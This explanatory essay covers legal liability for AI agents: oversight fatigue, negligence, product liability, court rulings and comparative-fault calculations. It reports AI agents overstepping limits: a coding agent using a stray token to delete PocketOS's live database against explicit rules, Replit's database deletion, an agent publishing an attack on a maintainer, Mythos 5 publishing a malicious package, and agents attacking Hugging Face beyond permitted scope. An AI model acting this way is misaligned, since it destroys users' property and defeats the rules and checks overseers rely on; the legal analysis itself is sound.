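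In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier screens actions so that the supervisor has fewer to judge. If it blocks three in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A user who then approves an action the classifier has just blocked has a weaker excuse than one who approves a routine request. But the classifier isn't reliable enough to replace the supervisor everywhere. In an earlier test, it missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

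After the AWS interruption, Amazon said that Kiro requests authorization by default. The engineer may have approved the deletion, approved something broader that included it, or worked with the default switched off. The public accounts don't show which, and each would justify a different judgment of the engineer.

### Legal rules for handing over control

Widen and Koopman want legislatures to decide in advance when responsibility passes from the machine to the person. *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) proposes four modes of operation (testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional), with rules for the transitions between them. *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (Widen and Koopman, 2024) adds a grace period, a specified period after a takeover request during which a court could not assign the human driver any fault. They also want to stop companies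 from using the complexity of shared control to defend against injured people's claims.

*A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (Koopman, 2023) emphasizes two rules for the supervisory mode. The vehicle must monitor the driver's attention effectively, and the driver must intervene when they can reasonably be expected to know to do so.

Choosing the length of a grace period is difficult. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which Europe uses, gives drivers 10 seconds. Mercedes uses the same figure for its Drive Pilot system, which brings the car to a controlled stop if the driver doesn't respond, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. But Widen and Koopman note in JURIST that a vehicle might hand over control in a situation from which no reasonable driver could recover in 10 seconds.

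The United Kingdom's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines a "user-in-charge" as someone who is in an authorized vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it because a self-driving feature is on. This person commits no offense arising from the way the vehicle drives. If the person takes over and something the vehicle did earlier leads to an offense, they are still not guilty unless their own driving after taking over fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

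The vehicle can issue a "transition demand", a request to take control within a set period, and the immunity normally ends when that period runs out. Under the Act, regulators must aim to ensure that any lawful user can perceive the demand and has enough time to prepare and take over. The vehicle must keep driving safely in the meantime and must deal safely with a person who never responds. If it fails to do so and an offense results, the user-in-charge keeps the immunity even after ignoring the demand. A user-in-charge who deliberately tampers with the vehicle to use the feature where it isn't authorized loses the immunity. Defendants generally have to prove that they were users-in-charge at the time and that the transition period had not ended, so they will depend heavily on the vehicle's records.

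These rules are not fully in force. Full implementation is expected in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles* reports that the government has asked for views on a minimum transition period. The government had not yet formally responded when Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* appeared.

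The Act also does not cover the hardest cases. Its immunity applies only to criminal offenses, and a vehicle qualifies only if it can drive safely without someone watching and ready to intervene immediately. Tesla drivers using Autopilot and safety drivers in test vehicles get no immunity, although complacency affects them most. A grace period also wouldn't help an engineer who has all day to answer a request but receives hundreds of them.

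Htin's proposal fits that engineer's case better. It would hold deployers negligent if they put a person in charge of an AI system without designing the job around what people can do. A deployer might have to build in friction, for example by having judges write down their reasoning before they see an algorithm's risk score. The deployer would also have to show supervisors when the system is uncertain and train them on how it fails. Htin argues that requiring oversight that people cannot reliably perform amounts to "mandating a breach of duty".

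Htin relies on the American judge Learned Hand's formula, under which it is negligent to skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose one in every 100,000 requests from an agent would destroy data worth $500,000, so the expected loss per request is $5. If reading a request carefully takes two minutes and costs $2 of an engineer's time, the formula seems to require it. But at 200 requests a day, that means nearly seven hours of reading. If the engineer gets so tired that they notice only one dangerous request in 20, the benefit of reading each request drops to 25 cents, which is less than the $2 it costs. It would be better for the agent to ask only about actions that nobody can undo, and the deployer can usually arrange that more easily than the engineer.

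Real cases rarely include the numbers the formula needs, so Htin is too optimistic in believing it would make a breach "mathematically evident". Supervisors can also get used to extra friction, just as they did to approval requests. Still, the example shows that a supervisor's duty can't be worked out without considering how someone else designed the job.

### How people divide blame

Judgments also depend on the instincts of whoever makes them. Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and colleagues (2020) tested those instincts in five studies. Participants read about a car with a main driver and a second driver who was supposed to correct the main driver's mistakes. Each could be a human or a machine. In the most important scenario, the main driver failed to avoid a pedestrian, the second driver failed to intervene, and the pedestrian died. Participants rated each driver from 0 to 100. The table shows how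 much more blame human drivers received than machines, after adjusting for which was the main driver. In the first three studies, the scores combine blame with causal responsibility.

| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short scenarios | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short scenarios | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Scenarios in which the car could hit one person or five | 3.6 |
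| 4 | 375 | Realistic news articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | Realistic news articles | 2.6 |

The human got more blame every time, but the effect was small in the largest and most representative sample. Participants in that sample gave the machine a score of about 66 when it was the main driver, so they still blamed it substantially.

Another comparison in the first study is more worrying for anyone judging a supervisor. A machine that drove badly scored 57 when a human was supposed to be watching it and 68 when a second machine had that job. The machine did exactly the same thing in both cases, so having a human supervisor seems in itself to have made people more lenient toward it.

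Results were different when only one driver made a mistake. If the main driver was driving correctly and the second driver swerved into the pedestrian, participants put most of the blame on the second driver, whether human or machine. The hacking scenarios in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* gave a similar result for AI agents. Neither result shows how people would judge an engineer who approves an agent's deletion without reading it, because the agent carries out the harmful act, as in the hacking scenarios, but the engineer also makes a mistake, as in the missed interventions.

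Awad and colleagues expect juries to be too lenient toward carmakers when both the driver and the car make mistakes, and they suggest that federal safety rules may be necessary to compensate. Marchant (2020) predicts that jurors will be particularly harsh on automated vehicles, partly because the technology is exotic and partly because it will hurt people despite promises of greater safety. Both could be right, because a jury can put most of the fault on the driver and still want to punish the company severely for its part. The Benavides jury took a middle position on fault, assigning Tesla about a third of it.

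Jurors also hear days of evidence, while participants in these studies read a short description, and the studies did not vary how much time the human had to react. A judge can ask a jury to decide what the supervisor could have seen and done before it assigns percentages of fault. The experiments may be a better guide to internal reviews than to trials, because managers often form an opinion within hours and may have designed the supervisor's job.

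Reviewers can check their reactions by imagining the same events with a second machine in the supervisor's place. If the agent's conduct looks worse, the human's presence has probably been making them too lenient toward the agent. A company can also repeat Anthropic's experiment with its own staff by hiding a harmless copy of the dangerous request among routine ones and counting how many colleagues approve it. If nearly all of them do, disciplining one engineer for approving the original is unlikely to prevent the next deletion. The engineer might still deserve discipline for something else, such as breaking company rules by switching off the checks.

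## Judging the companies and the agent's conduct

In late April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent asked nobody first and the deletion took about nine seconds, so no supervisor made a decision that could be judged. Any fault has to lie with the companies that built the agent, connected it to other systems or gave it access.

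*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what happened. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a copy of a system that engineers use for testing, when it ran into a credential problem. It found an access token for PocketOS's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. The volume held the live database, and the backups were stored close enough to be deleted with it. The agent broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it.

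PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach and stored its backups elsewhere. The maker of Cursor or the cloud provider could have required confirmation before a deletion, and Anthropic could have trained the model to follow its rules more reliably. Any of these measures might have prevented the loss, but a company was negligent only if it was unreasonable not to take the measure.

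### From an agent's act to a company's fault

A claimant can argue that a company was careless, that its product was defective, or that it should be liable for the agent's conduct as it would be for an employee's. In *Nature, Nurture, or Neither?*, Shrestha explains the three kinds of product defect that US law recognizes.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Where proof tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
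| Negligence | A reasonable company would have taken a precaution that this one skipped, and it would have prevented the harm | The company holds the evidence of what it knew and what the precaution would have changed |
| Design defect | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk | Usually only the developer can build and test the alternative |
| Manufacturing defect | The product departed from its intended design | Every copy of a model is the same, and nobody has specified what it should do in every situation |
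| Failure to warn | The company gave no adequate warning of a danger it knew of or could have foreseen, and this led to the harm | People often ignore warnings, so a better one might have changed nothing |
| Responsibility as for an employee | The agent was doing the company's work and did it carelessly | The agent is not a legal person |

Permissions are usually the easiest thing to challenge in a negligence claim, because they are documented and a jury can understand them. PocketOS's customers could point to a token that allowed deletion and was stored in a file the agent could read. A complaint about monitoring would be weaker, because no person could have stepped in within nine seconds.

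Proving that a developer trained its model badly is much harder. The claimant has to identify a better method and show that it would have prevented this harm. Anthropic's experiments on Mythos 5 provide some of that evidence, which is unusual. A claimant could present the copy of the model that had practiced on impossible tasks as a reasonable alternative design. Anthropic could answer that such practice had made another version less usable, and that the experiment did not show whether the practice would have prevented the harm.

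Warnings matter most when a person relies on an AI system's statements. Yao discusses *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. If an interface presents invented cases as ones it has retrieved, Yao thinks the developer may be liable for negligent misrepresentation. If the interface labels them as unverified and includes an instruction to check a legal database, a lawyer who doesn't check is mainly to blame. A general notice that AI can make mistakes falls in between, since it doesn't identify which statements need checking.

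US courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character Technologies over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used its chatbot, but only where they concerned the app's design, not the ideas it expressed.

Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, although an employer's liability for its employees does not currently extend to AI agents. A company that hired human writers would be liable for their inaccuracies, and letting it avoid that liability by using AI would reward it for replacing the writers.

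Yao borrows another rule from employment law. An employer remains liable when an employee makes a minor detour from the job, but not when the employee abandons it for their own purposes, which lawyers call a frolic. Yao argues that if an agent replaces the user's goal with another, the user should not be liable and the developer should be strictly liable, meaning liable even if it took reasonable care. The analogy supports releasing the user from liability but doesn't by itself support holding the developer liable, because after a human frolic the employee is liable, not whoever trained them. Yao therefore also has to show that an agent is defective if it can abandon its task without checking with anyone.

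The PocketOS deletion was not a frolic in this sense, because the agent was still trying to fix a problem with its task. Yao compares such cases to hiring an independent contractor, where the client chooses the result and the contractor chooses the method. The client is generally not liable for the contractor's methods, so liability would shift to the companies that gave the agent its abilities without adequate limits. PocketOS was both the client and one of those companies.

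### Four yardsticks for the agent's conduct

If a company is responsible for an agent's conduct as it would be for an employee's, a court needs a standard for judging that conduct. An investigator also needs one to estimate how a careful agent would have changed the outcome.

The most familiar standard compares the agent with a reasonable human in its place. Widen and Koopman propose it for automated vehicles, whose manufacturers would have to pay when the computer drives worse than a careful person. Its main advantage is that victims keep their protection when a company replaces a person with a machine. But people and agents have different strengths. A tired engineer might have an excuse for not reading 300 pages of documentation before deleting something, while an agent can often read them in minutes.

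An investigator can also compare the agent with similar systems by giving several models the same transcript, as Anthropic did with nine models at the point where Mythos 5 published its malicious package. The results are measurable, but the standard is too low if every system on the market is careless. Courts have faced this problem with human industries. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tugboat owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still found the tugs unfit for the voyage, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

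Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard looks at how companies built the agent. It has four requirements:

- **Confirmation.** The agent must describe any high-risk action and get approval first. High-risk actions include those that nobody can undo, that affect third parties, or that have serious financial or legal consequences.
- **Honesty about uncertainty.** The interface must show sources and signs of doubt when a person might rely on a recommendation.
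- **Checks during the task.** The agent must periodically verify that it is still pursuing the user's goal, especially in long or sensitive tasks.
- **Logs.** Whoever controls the records must keep them in a form that reveals tampering. If they are missing, a court may assume that they would have hurt that party's case.

A court can check for these features without judging whether a model's reasoning was sensible, which most judges and juries are poorly equipped to do. But an agent could have all four features and still behave stupidly. And the confirmation requirement works only if it applies to few actions, because people who get many requests stop noticing the dangerous ones.

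Many legal rules depend on what someone intended, but Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that current AI systems have no intentions in the human sense. If courts insisted on finding intent, companies could avoid liability by using AI. Ayres and Balkin propose that the law either attribute an intention to the system, for example by presuming that it intends the foreseeable results of its actions, or apply an objective standard of care. In either case, the people and companies behind the system are responsible, and they should not owe less care because they used AI instead of a person. Both approaches avoid arguments about whether the PocketOS agent "knew" it was breaking its rules, but they don't specify how much care is enough.

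The table applies each yardstick to PocketOS and to an invented variation. In the variation, the agent's rules allow it to delete test data, and someone has mistakenly labeled the live volume as test data. Nothing the agent can see suggests that the label is wrong.

| Yardstick | What happened at PocketOS | With the misleading label |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable human | Careless: a competent engineer would not use a stray token to delete a volume against the rules | Probably not careless |
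| Reasonable system | Unknown until someone gives other agents the same transcript | Careless only if comparable agents would have checked further |
| Reasonable Agent | Below the standard: nothing required confirmation before the deletion | Still below the standard |
| Risky agent without intentions | The companies are liable if they did too little to reduce the risk | The same, but the agent's conduct is weaker evidence against them |

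For the real incident, the choice of standard matters little, because the agent behaved badly by almost any standard and the missing confirmation was a plain weakness in the design. In the case of the misleading label, the agent would not be at fault by the human standard, but the design would still be at fault by Yao's. Both results can be right, because a company can be at fault for omitting a cheap safeguard even when its agent behaved as well as a careful person would have.

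### When someone else's act breaks the link

A careless developer may avoid liability if something unforeseeable happened between its carelessness and the harm. US courts call such an event a superseding cause. In an old case about a railroad that spilled gasoline, the court held that the railroad would not be liable if a third party had set the gasoline on fire deliberately, but could be liable if someone had lit it carelessly.

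In *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, Kowert (2017) argues that this doctrine has lost most of its force. Modern courts mostly ask whether the harm was among the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless, and those risks can include even a crime by someone else. In *Derdiarian v. Felix*, a driver who had not taken his epilepsy medication had a seizure and crashed into a construction site, knocking a worker into boiling liquid. The contractor had not protected the site properly. The court allowed a jury to hold the contractor liable, because liability does not require foreseeing exactly how an accident will happen.

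The doctrine is weakest when the defendant's job was to prevent what happened. In Judge Richard Posner's example, a zoo that lets a tiger escape cannot avoid liability by blaming the tiger. A developer is in a similar position if it fails to protect an email assistant from malicious instructions and an attacker sends some, or if it omits limits on an agent because it expects the agent to behave well. After Replit's agent deleted a live database in July 2025, the maker of a coding agent could hardly call another such deletion unforeseeable.

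A user or deployer can more plausibly argue that the agent's act was unforeseeable. Someone who asks an ordinary assistant to book a flight has no reason to expect it to break into an airline's computers. But this argument weakens as a person knowingly gives an agent more freedom. Yao describes an agent that wrote and published a personal attack on a software maintainer in February 2026, after the maintainer rejected its code. Its operator had reportedly let it find bugs, respond to other people and blog, and had not reviewed the post. The operator may not have foreseen an attack on that maintainer, but could have foreseen that an unsupervised agent with a blog would publish something harmful about somebody.

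A developer is more likely to be cleared of fault for a user's misuse if the user removed a safeguard. Shrestha reports that courts are likely to clear a manufacturer when a user has tampered with a machine's safety features, even if the tampering was foreseeable. Turning off permission checks through a built-in setting is different, because the developer chose to offer that setting. Yao would assign more fault to a user who made an informed choice of this kind, but would not excuse a design that allows fabricated accusations or other legally serious acts.

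Kowert expects most human errors around AI to reduce the developer's percentage of fault instead of ending its liability. That seems right for careless users but less certain for criminals, because some courts still give much more weight to a deliberate crime. Kowert wrote before modern AI agents existed, but the reasoning from *Derdiarian* applies well to them.

### The plea that the AI acted on its own

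Companies have had little success so far in arguing that an AI system was responsible for its own conduct. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, which contradicted another page of the airline's website. Air Canada refused the refund and denied responsibility for the chatbot's information. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, said this amounted to calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

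The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had no reason to think that one part of the website was less reliable than another. Such tribunal decisions don't bind other courts. The case was also easy in one respect, because the chatbot spoke to a customer on the company's behalf.

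Since January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Assembly's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis prepared for legislators, gives the example of a company that skips tests of its navigation software. A car using the software meets an unmarked road closure, speeds up and hits a pedestrian. The pedestrian's claim would succeed if they showed flaws in the design or testing, regardless of whether the AI acted autonomously.

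TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected that the bill risked creating strict liability by removing arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error. But an amendment expressly preserved other defenses, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A developer therefore can't avoid liability just by saying that the agent chose to delete a database, but it can still argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen such a deletion.

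Munich Regional Court I (2026) ruled in May against Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. When someone searched for a Munich publisher's name together with the German word for "scam", an overview answered "Yes" and described subscription traps. It also linked the publisher to companies it had no connection with, though none of the pages cited in the overview made that link. Google argued that it only displayed other people's information, and that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court held that the overview was Google's own statement, because Google's system had composed it and only Google could influence how that system worked. It ordered Google to stop or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

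The court attributed the AI's output to Google without finding Google careless. The publishers wanted an injunction, not damages, and German law does not require fault for an injunction of this kind. The court added that Google could have compared the overview with its sources, at least once the publishers complained. Security Management reports that Google will appeal.

German courts are not converging on this position as clearly as Vetrugno (2026) suggests in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, which cites decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court declined to treat AI summaries as the search operator's own commercial statements, because users understand that the summaries come from other websites. The law firm Grunecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) finds the Berlin view closer to how such searches work. The Berlin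 case concerned trademarks and unfair competition rather than a company's reputation, which may explain part of the difference. The Federal Court of Justice may settle the matter, since the Hamm court has allowed an appeal.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also rejects the idea that agents are independent actors. At a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, he compared an agent to a tool that does what it is told. He said that when companies claimed a system had escaped human control, audit trails later showed it had been following instructions. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, calls this the administration's clearest message yet on liability for agents. The FTC has reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR.

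Ferguson's description doesn't fit every case. The PocketOS agent broke its written rules, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been told to use only one specified vulnerability in each exercise. But companies can also be responsible for agents that disobey, if they knew that agents sometimes do so and gave them dangerous access anyway. As Brinsa notes, Ferguson was stating an enforcement policy, and no court has adopted it.

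Criminal law leaves a larger gap. The main US hacking statute applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, but a developer whose agent breaks into a company may not have intended any break-in. Paul Ohm, a law professor, told a Senate subcommittee that such laws are poorly suited to agents. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a warning by Gabriel Weil, another law professor, that an agent could do something criminal by human standards and current law might hold nobody liable for it. Ayres and Balkin's presumption of intent would close the gap, but it would be a harsh basis for convicting a person who did not intend the crime, and is easier to defend when the only question is who pays for the damage.

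### Europe's new rules on defective products

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Besides the presumption for technically complex cases, it has several rules that help claimants with the usual gaps in proof. Suppose a family asks an agent to sort its photographs and the agent deletes them.

The family must first present enough evidence to make its claim plausible. A court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the transcript, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Deleting photographs when asked to sort them looks like an obvious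 malfunction. Once the family has established a defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It also has a defense if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defense in some circumstances. A developer will find this defense hard to use for unwanted deletions, which are a well-known problem. It also cannot normally escape liability by showing that the defect appeared only after release if the cause was an update under its control or its failure to supply a necessary security update.

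An attacker's involvement does not reduce what the company owes the family, but the family's own carelessness can. The company also cannot exclude its liability by contract.

PocketOS could not have used any of this, because its loss came too early and the directive compensates only individuals. A business that loses data to an agent still has to rely on a negligence claim or its contracts.

### Contracts and purely financial loss

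Negligence law often gives no compensation for purely financial loss, meaning lost money that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. In the 1973 English case *Spartan Steel v. Martin*, contractors carelessly cut a power cable, and a steel factory lost electricity for more than 14 hours. The factory recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the profit on that metal, but not the profit on four more batches it would have processed if the power had stayed on. Many US courts apply a similar restriction, partly because one mistake can cost a huge number of people money.

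An agent that takes down a booking system mostly causes financial loss without property damage. A car rental business that could not take bookings after the PocketOS deletion, for example, might have lost a week's income. It could probably sue PocketOS under their contract, but it may have had no contract with Anthropic, with the maker of Cursor, or with the cloud provider. US courts interpreting insurance policies have disagreed about whether lost data counts as property damage.

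The restriction has exceptions. Moffatt recovered a purely financial loss because he relied on information that Air Canada had carelessly given him. A business that acts on an agent's false report might be able to make the same argument, but a business harmed by an agent's deletion usually could not.

A contract between the parties can reduce or remove the compensation that negligence law would have allowed. *Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) lists limits on liability, disclaimers of implied warranties and indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses. Suppose a bookkeeping firm pays $3,000 a year for an agent that carelessly destroys records worth $400,000. If the contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees, the firm can recover at most $3,000, even if a court would put most of the fault on the developer. If the firm has also agreed to indemnify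 the developer, it may have to reimburse the developer for claims by the firm's own clients.

AB 316 does not mention contract terms that cap liability. It stops a developer from blaming the AI's autonomy, but relying on a cap doesn't require that argument. Other rules sometimes limit these terms. In England, a business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and standard terms that limit its liability for other losses must be reasonable. Courts in many US states refuse to enforce a cap where the company was grossly negligent. A small customer may struggle to prove gross negligence without the developer's records.

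### Whether developers escape too easily

Tschider argues that contracts prevent many injured people from recovering damages, and that victims struggle to prove a defect in a system that even its designers may not understand. Companies can also put a person in charge of the AI and then blame that person. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) also sees essential gaps in liability for agents, especially for model developers.

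Some legislators want to hold developers liable more often. Stanciuc reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed making developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Representative Lori Trahan has released a draft bill that would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Under Trahan's approach, victims would not have to investigate how a developer trained its model, which is difficult.

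On the other side, Kowert worried that liability could force AI companies to close and deprive society of useful products. In 2024, when the FTC penalized Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake customer reviews, Ferguson argued that the developer of a general-purpose tool shouldn't be responsible for everything people do with it. In Ferguson's view, the company was liable only if it knew or had reason to know that a customer would use the tool to break the law. The FTC set the penalty order aside in December 2025, observing that "almost all tools have both legal and illegal uses" (quoted in Mondaq).

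That argument is strong when a person chooses the illegal use, as with fake reviews, but much weaker when nobody does. PocketOS did not ask for a deletion, so a developer can't defend its product by blaming the customer's bad intentions. The developer can point to how PocketOS stored its tokens and backups, which is a reason to divide the loss but not to release the developer altogether.

Some people who otherwise disagree about regulation think existing law is adequate. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, who formerly led the White House's AI policy, prefer liability under current law to new rules. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, has called for enforcing existing laws against dangerous AI products, according to Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026). Their argument is strongest when an AI system physically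 injures someone, because negligence and product liability law were made for such cases and contracts have the least power to override those laws there.

Critics have the better case on financial losses, particularly those of small businesses. The bookkeeping firm can't inspect the model, probably can't negotiate the contract, and gets no help from the European directive. A large bank, by contrast, can demand a higher liability cap, test the agent before using it, and insure against the remaining risk. Making developers strictly liable to every business customer would protect the firm, but it would also make them pay for risks that the bank accepted in exchange for a lower price. A narrower reform would stop developers from using standard terms to avoid paying small customers for losses caused by the developer's negligence. The firm would still have to prove negligence, so it would also need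 access to the transcript.

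## Dividing fault into percentages and money

If the bookkeeping firm proved negligence, the developer would probably reply that the firm had been careless too. Until the 1970s, that reply would have defeated the claim in most US states. Most courts now assign each side a percentage of the fault and reduce the damages to match.

### From all or nothing to percentages

In November 1968, Nga Li turned left across three lanes of traffic in Los Angeles to reach a service station. A taxi came over the crest of a hill, drove through a yellow light at an unsafe speed and hit her car. The trial judge found both drivers negligent, so Li received nothing. Under the rule of contributory negligence, which courts usually trace to an 1809 English decision, claimants whose own carelessness helped cause their injuries could recover nothing, even from someone much more careless.

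Judges had made exceptions. A careless claimant could still win if the defendant had the last clear chance to prevent the accident, but then the defendant had to pay the full damages. Juries also made exceptions by ignoring the judge's instructions and awarding a reduced sum.

The Florida Supreme Court abandoned the rule in *Hoffman v. Jones* (1973). It explained that courts had adopted the rule to protect growing industries, especially transportation, and that this no longer justified putting a whole loss on one of two careless people. The court was also not persuaded by the argument that the rule worked tolerably well because jurors disobeyed it. The Supreme Court of California made the same change in *Li v. Yellow Cab Co.* (1975).

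Both courts chose the pure form of comparative negligence, which reduces a claimant's damages by the claimant's own percentage of fault, however high that is. In the Florida court's example, one driver is 80 percent responsible for a crash and suffers $20,000 in damage. The other driver is 20 percent responsible and unhurt, and owes the first driver $4,000. The more careless driver collects money because, the court reasoned, liability should depend on the damage people cause rather than the damage they suffer.

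Most states have a modified form, in which claimants with too much of the fault recover nothing. The cutoff is a share of 50 percent or more under a 50% bar, and more than 50 percent under a 51% bar. *What Are We Comparing in Comparative Negligence?* (Edelman, 2007) cites a 2002 count of 14 states with the 50% bar and 21 with the 51% bar. Florida passed a law adopting the 51% bar in 2023. A handful of states and Washington, D.C., still use contributory negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Contributory Negligence and Apportionment of Fault*.

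Supporters of a bar think it is morally wrong for someone to recover damages from a person who was less at fault. The California court replied that a bar keeps the "lottery aspect" of the old rule and only changes the point at which a claimant loses everything. A claimant with 49 percent of the fault recovers 51 percent of the damages, while one with 50 percent may recover nothing. In Wisconsin, such a bar had led to numerous appeals over whether the two sides were equally negligent.

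### What the jury has to decide

Edelman reproduces a verdict form that Colorado's Supreme Court approved. Jurors first decide whether the defendant was negligent and whether that negligence was a proximate cause of the loss, meaning a cause close enough to count in law. They then answer the same questions about the claimant. If every answer is yes, they divide the combined negligence between the two by percentage. They state the full damages separately, and the judge calculates the award.

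The form doesn't explain how to choose the percentages. The best-known guidance is section 8 of the volume on apportionment in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of US law by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It lists two factors:

- the nature of the person's risky conduct, including any awareness of the risk, indifference to it, or intent to cause the harm;
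- the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm.

Under the first factor, an engineer who knowingly switched off an agent's permission checks deserves a larger share of fault than one who misread a request, although the Shapley value could give both the same share. The second factor depends partly on how the risk a person created compares with the harm that happened. If a firm carelessly lets an agent read confidential files and the agent deletes them, the firm's share should be smaller than if the agent had leaked them, because the main risk of giving it access was a leak.

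The Restatement calls these percentages shares of "responsibility". It avoids the word "causation" because that would wrongly suggest that jurors can split a single injury into the parts that each person caused.

### One loss under different rules

Suppose an AI agent steering a delivery vehicle at night hits a cyclist riding without lights. A remote operator was supposed to stop the vehicle but was watching television. The company that built and runs the vehicle had not tested it properly with unlit cyclists. The cyclist's losses come to $1,000,000, and a jury puts 40 percent of the fault on the cyclist, 25 percent on the operator and 35 percent on the company. The operator is self-employed. If she were an employee, the company would normally have to pay her share as well.

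After the reduction for the cyclist's own fault, $600,000 remains. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own percentage of the loss, so the company owes $350,000 and the operator owes $250,000. Under joint and several liability, the cyclist can collect the whole $600,000 from either of them. *A Critique of the Restatement (Third), Apportionment* (2000) describes the traditional version in Pennsylvania, where a claimant could choose one wrongdoer to pay the entire judgment but, once paid, could not pursue the others. If the company pays everything, it can usually try to recover $250,000 from the operator.

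The table shows what the company has to pay the cyclist. In the last column, the jury puts 55 percent of the fault on the cyclist, 20 percent on the operator and 25 percent on the company, and everyone can pay.

| Rule | Cyclist 40% at fault, operator can pay | Cyclist 40% at fault, operator cannot pay | Cyclist 55% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
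| Pure form, several liability | $350,000 | $350,000 | $250,000 |
| Pure form, joint and several liability | Up to $600,000, with a claim against the operator for $250,000 | $600,000 | Up to $450,000, with a claim against the operator for $200,000 |
| 50% or 51% bar, several liability | $350,000 | $350,000 | Nothing |
| 50% or 51% bar, joint and several liability | Up to $600,000, with a claim against the operator for $250,000 | $600,000 | Nothing |

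If the operator has no money, someone else must bear the operator's $250,000 share. Under several liability, the cyclist bears it, and so takes 65 percent of the loss despite being 40 percent at fault. Under joint and several liability, the company bears it, and so pays 60 percent despite being 35 percent at fault. Some states instead divide the missing share between the remaining parties in proportion to their fault, in which case the company would pay about $467,000.

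California has a different compromise. USLegal notes that each defendant there is only severally liable for non-economic damages, such as pain and suffering. If the cyclist's loss were $600,000 in medical bills and lost earnings and $400,000 in pain and suffering, the company would pay $360,000 of the first amount and $140,000 of the second, or $500,000 in total. Colorado is stricter with claimants. In 2023 the Colorado Court of Appeals held that a state statute rules out joint and several liability even when nobody can divide the damages.

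The two modified forms give different results only when the claimant's share is exactly 50 percent. The cyclist would then get nothing under a 50 percent bar and $500,000 under a 51 percent bar. Some states, including Wisconsin, also compare the claimant's fault with each defendant's separately. The cyclist would recover nothing there even with 40 percent of the fault, because the operator and the company each had less.

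The result also depends on who is listed on the verdict form. Suppose the cyclist settles with the operator and sues only the company. Under the Florida statute, *Comparative fault* (Florida Senate, 2026), the company can still ask the jury to assign fault to the operator, but it must raise the matter before trial and prove that the operator was at fault. The company then still owes $350,000.

If the jury could consider only the cyclist and the company, and kept their fault in the same ratio, the cyclist's share would rise to 53 percent and the company's to 47 percent. The company would owe about $467,000 under the pure form but nothing under a modified form. A claimant near the threshold may therefore want the jury to assign some fault to the absent operator.

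Fault assigned to someone outside the case can also reduce what an innocent claimant receives. In the Florida Supreme Court's *YH Investments, Inc. v. Godales*, the jury valued a child's pain and suffering at $42,500 but assigned half the fault to the child's mother, so the defendant owed $21,250.

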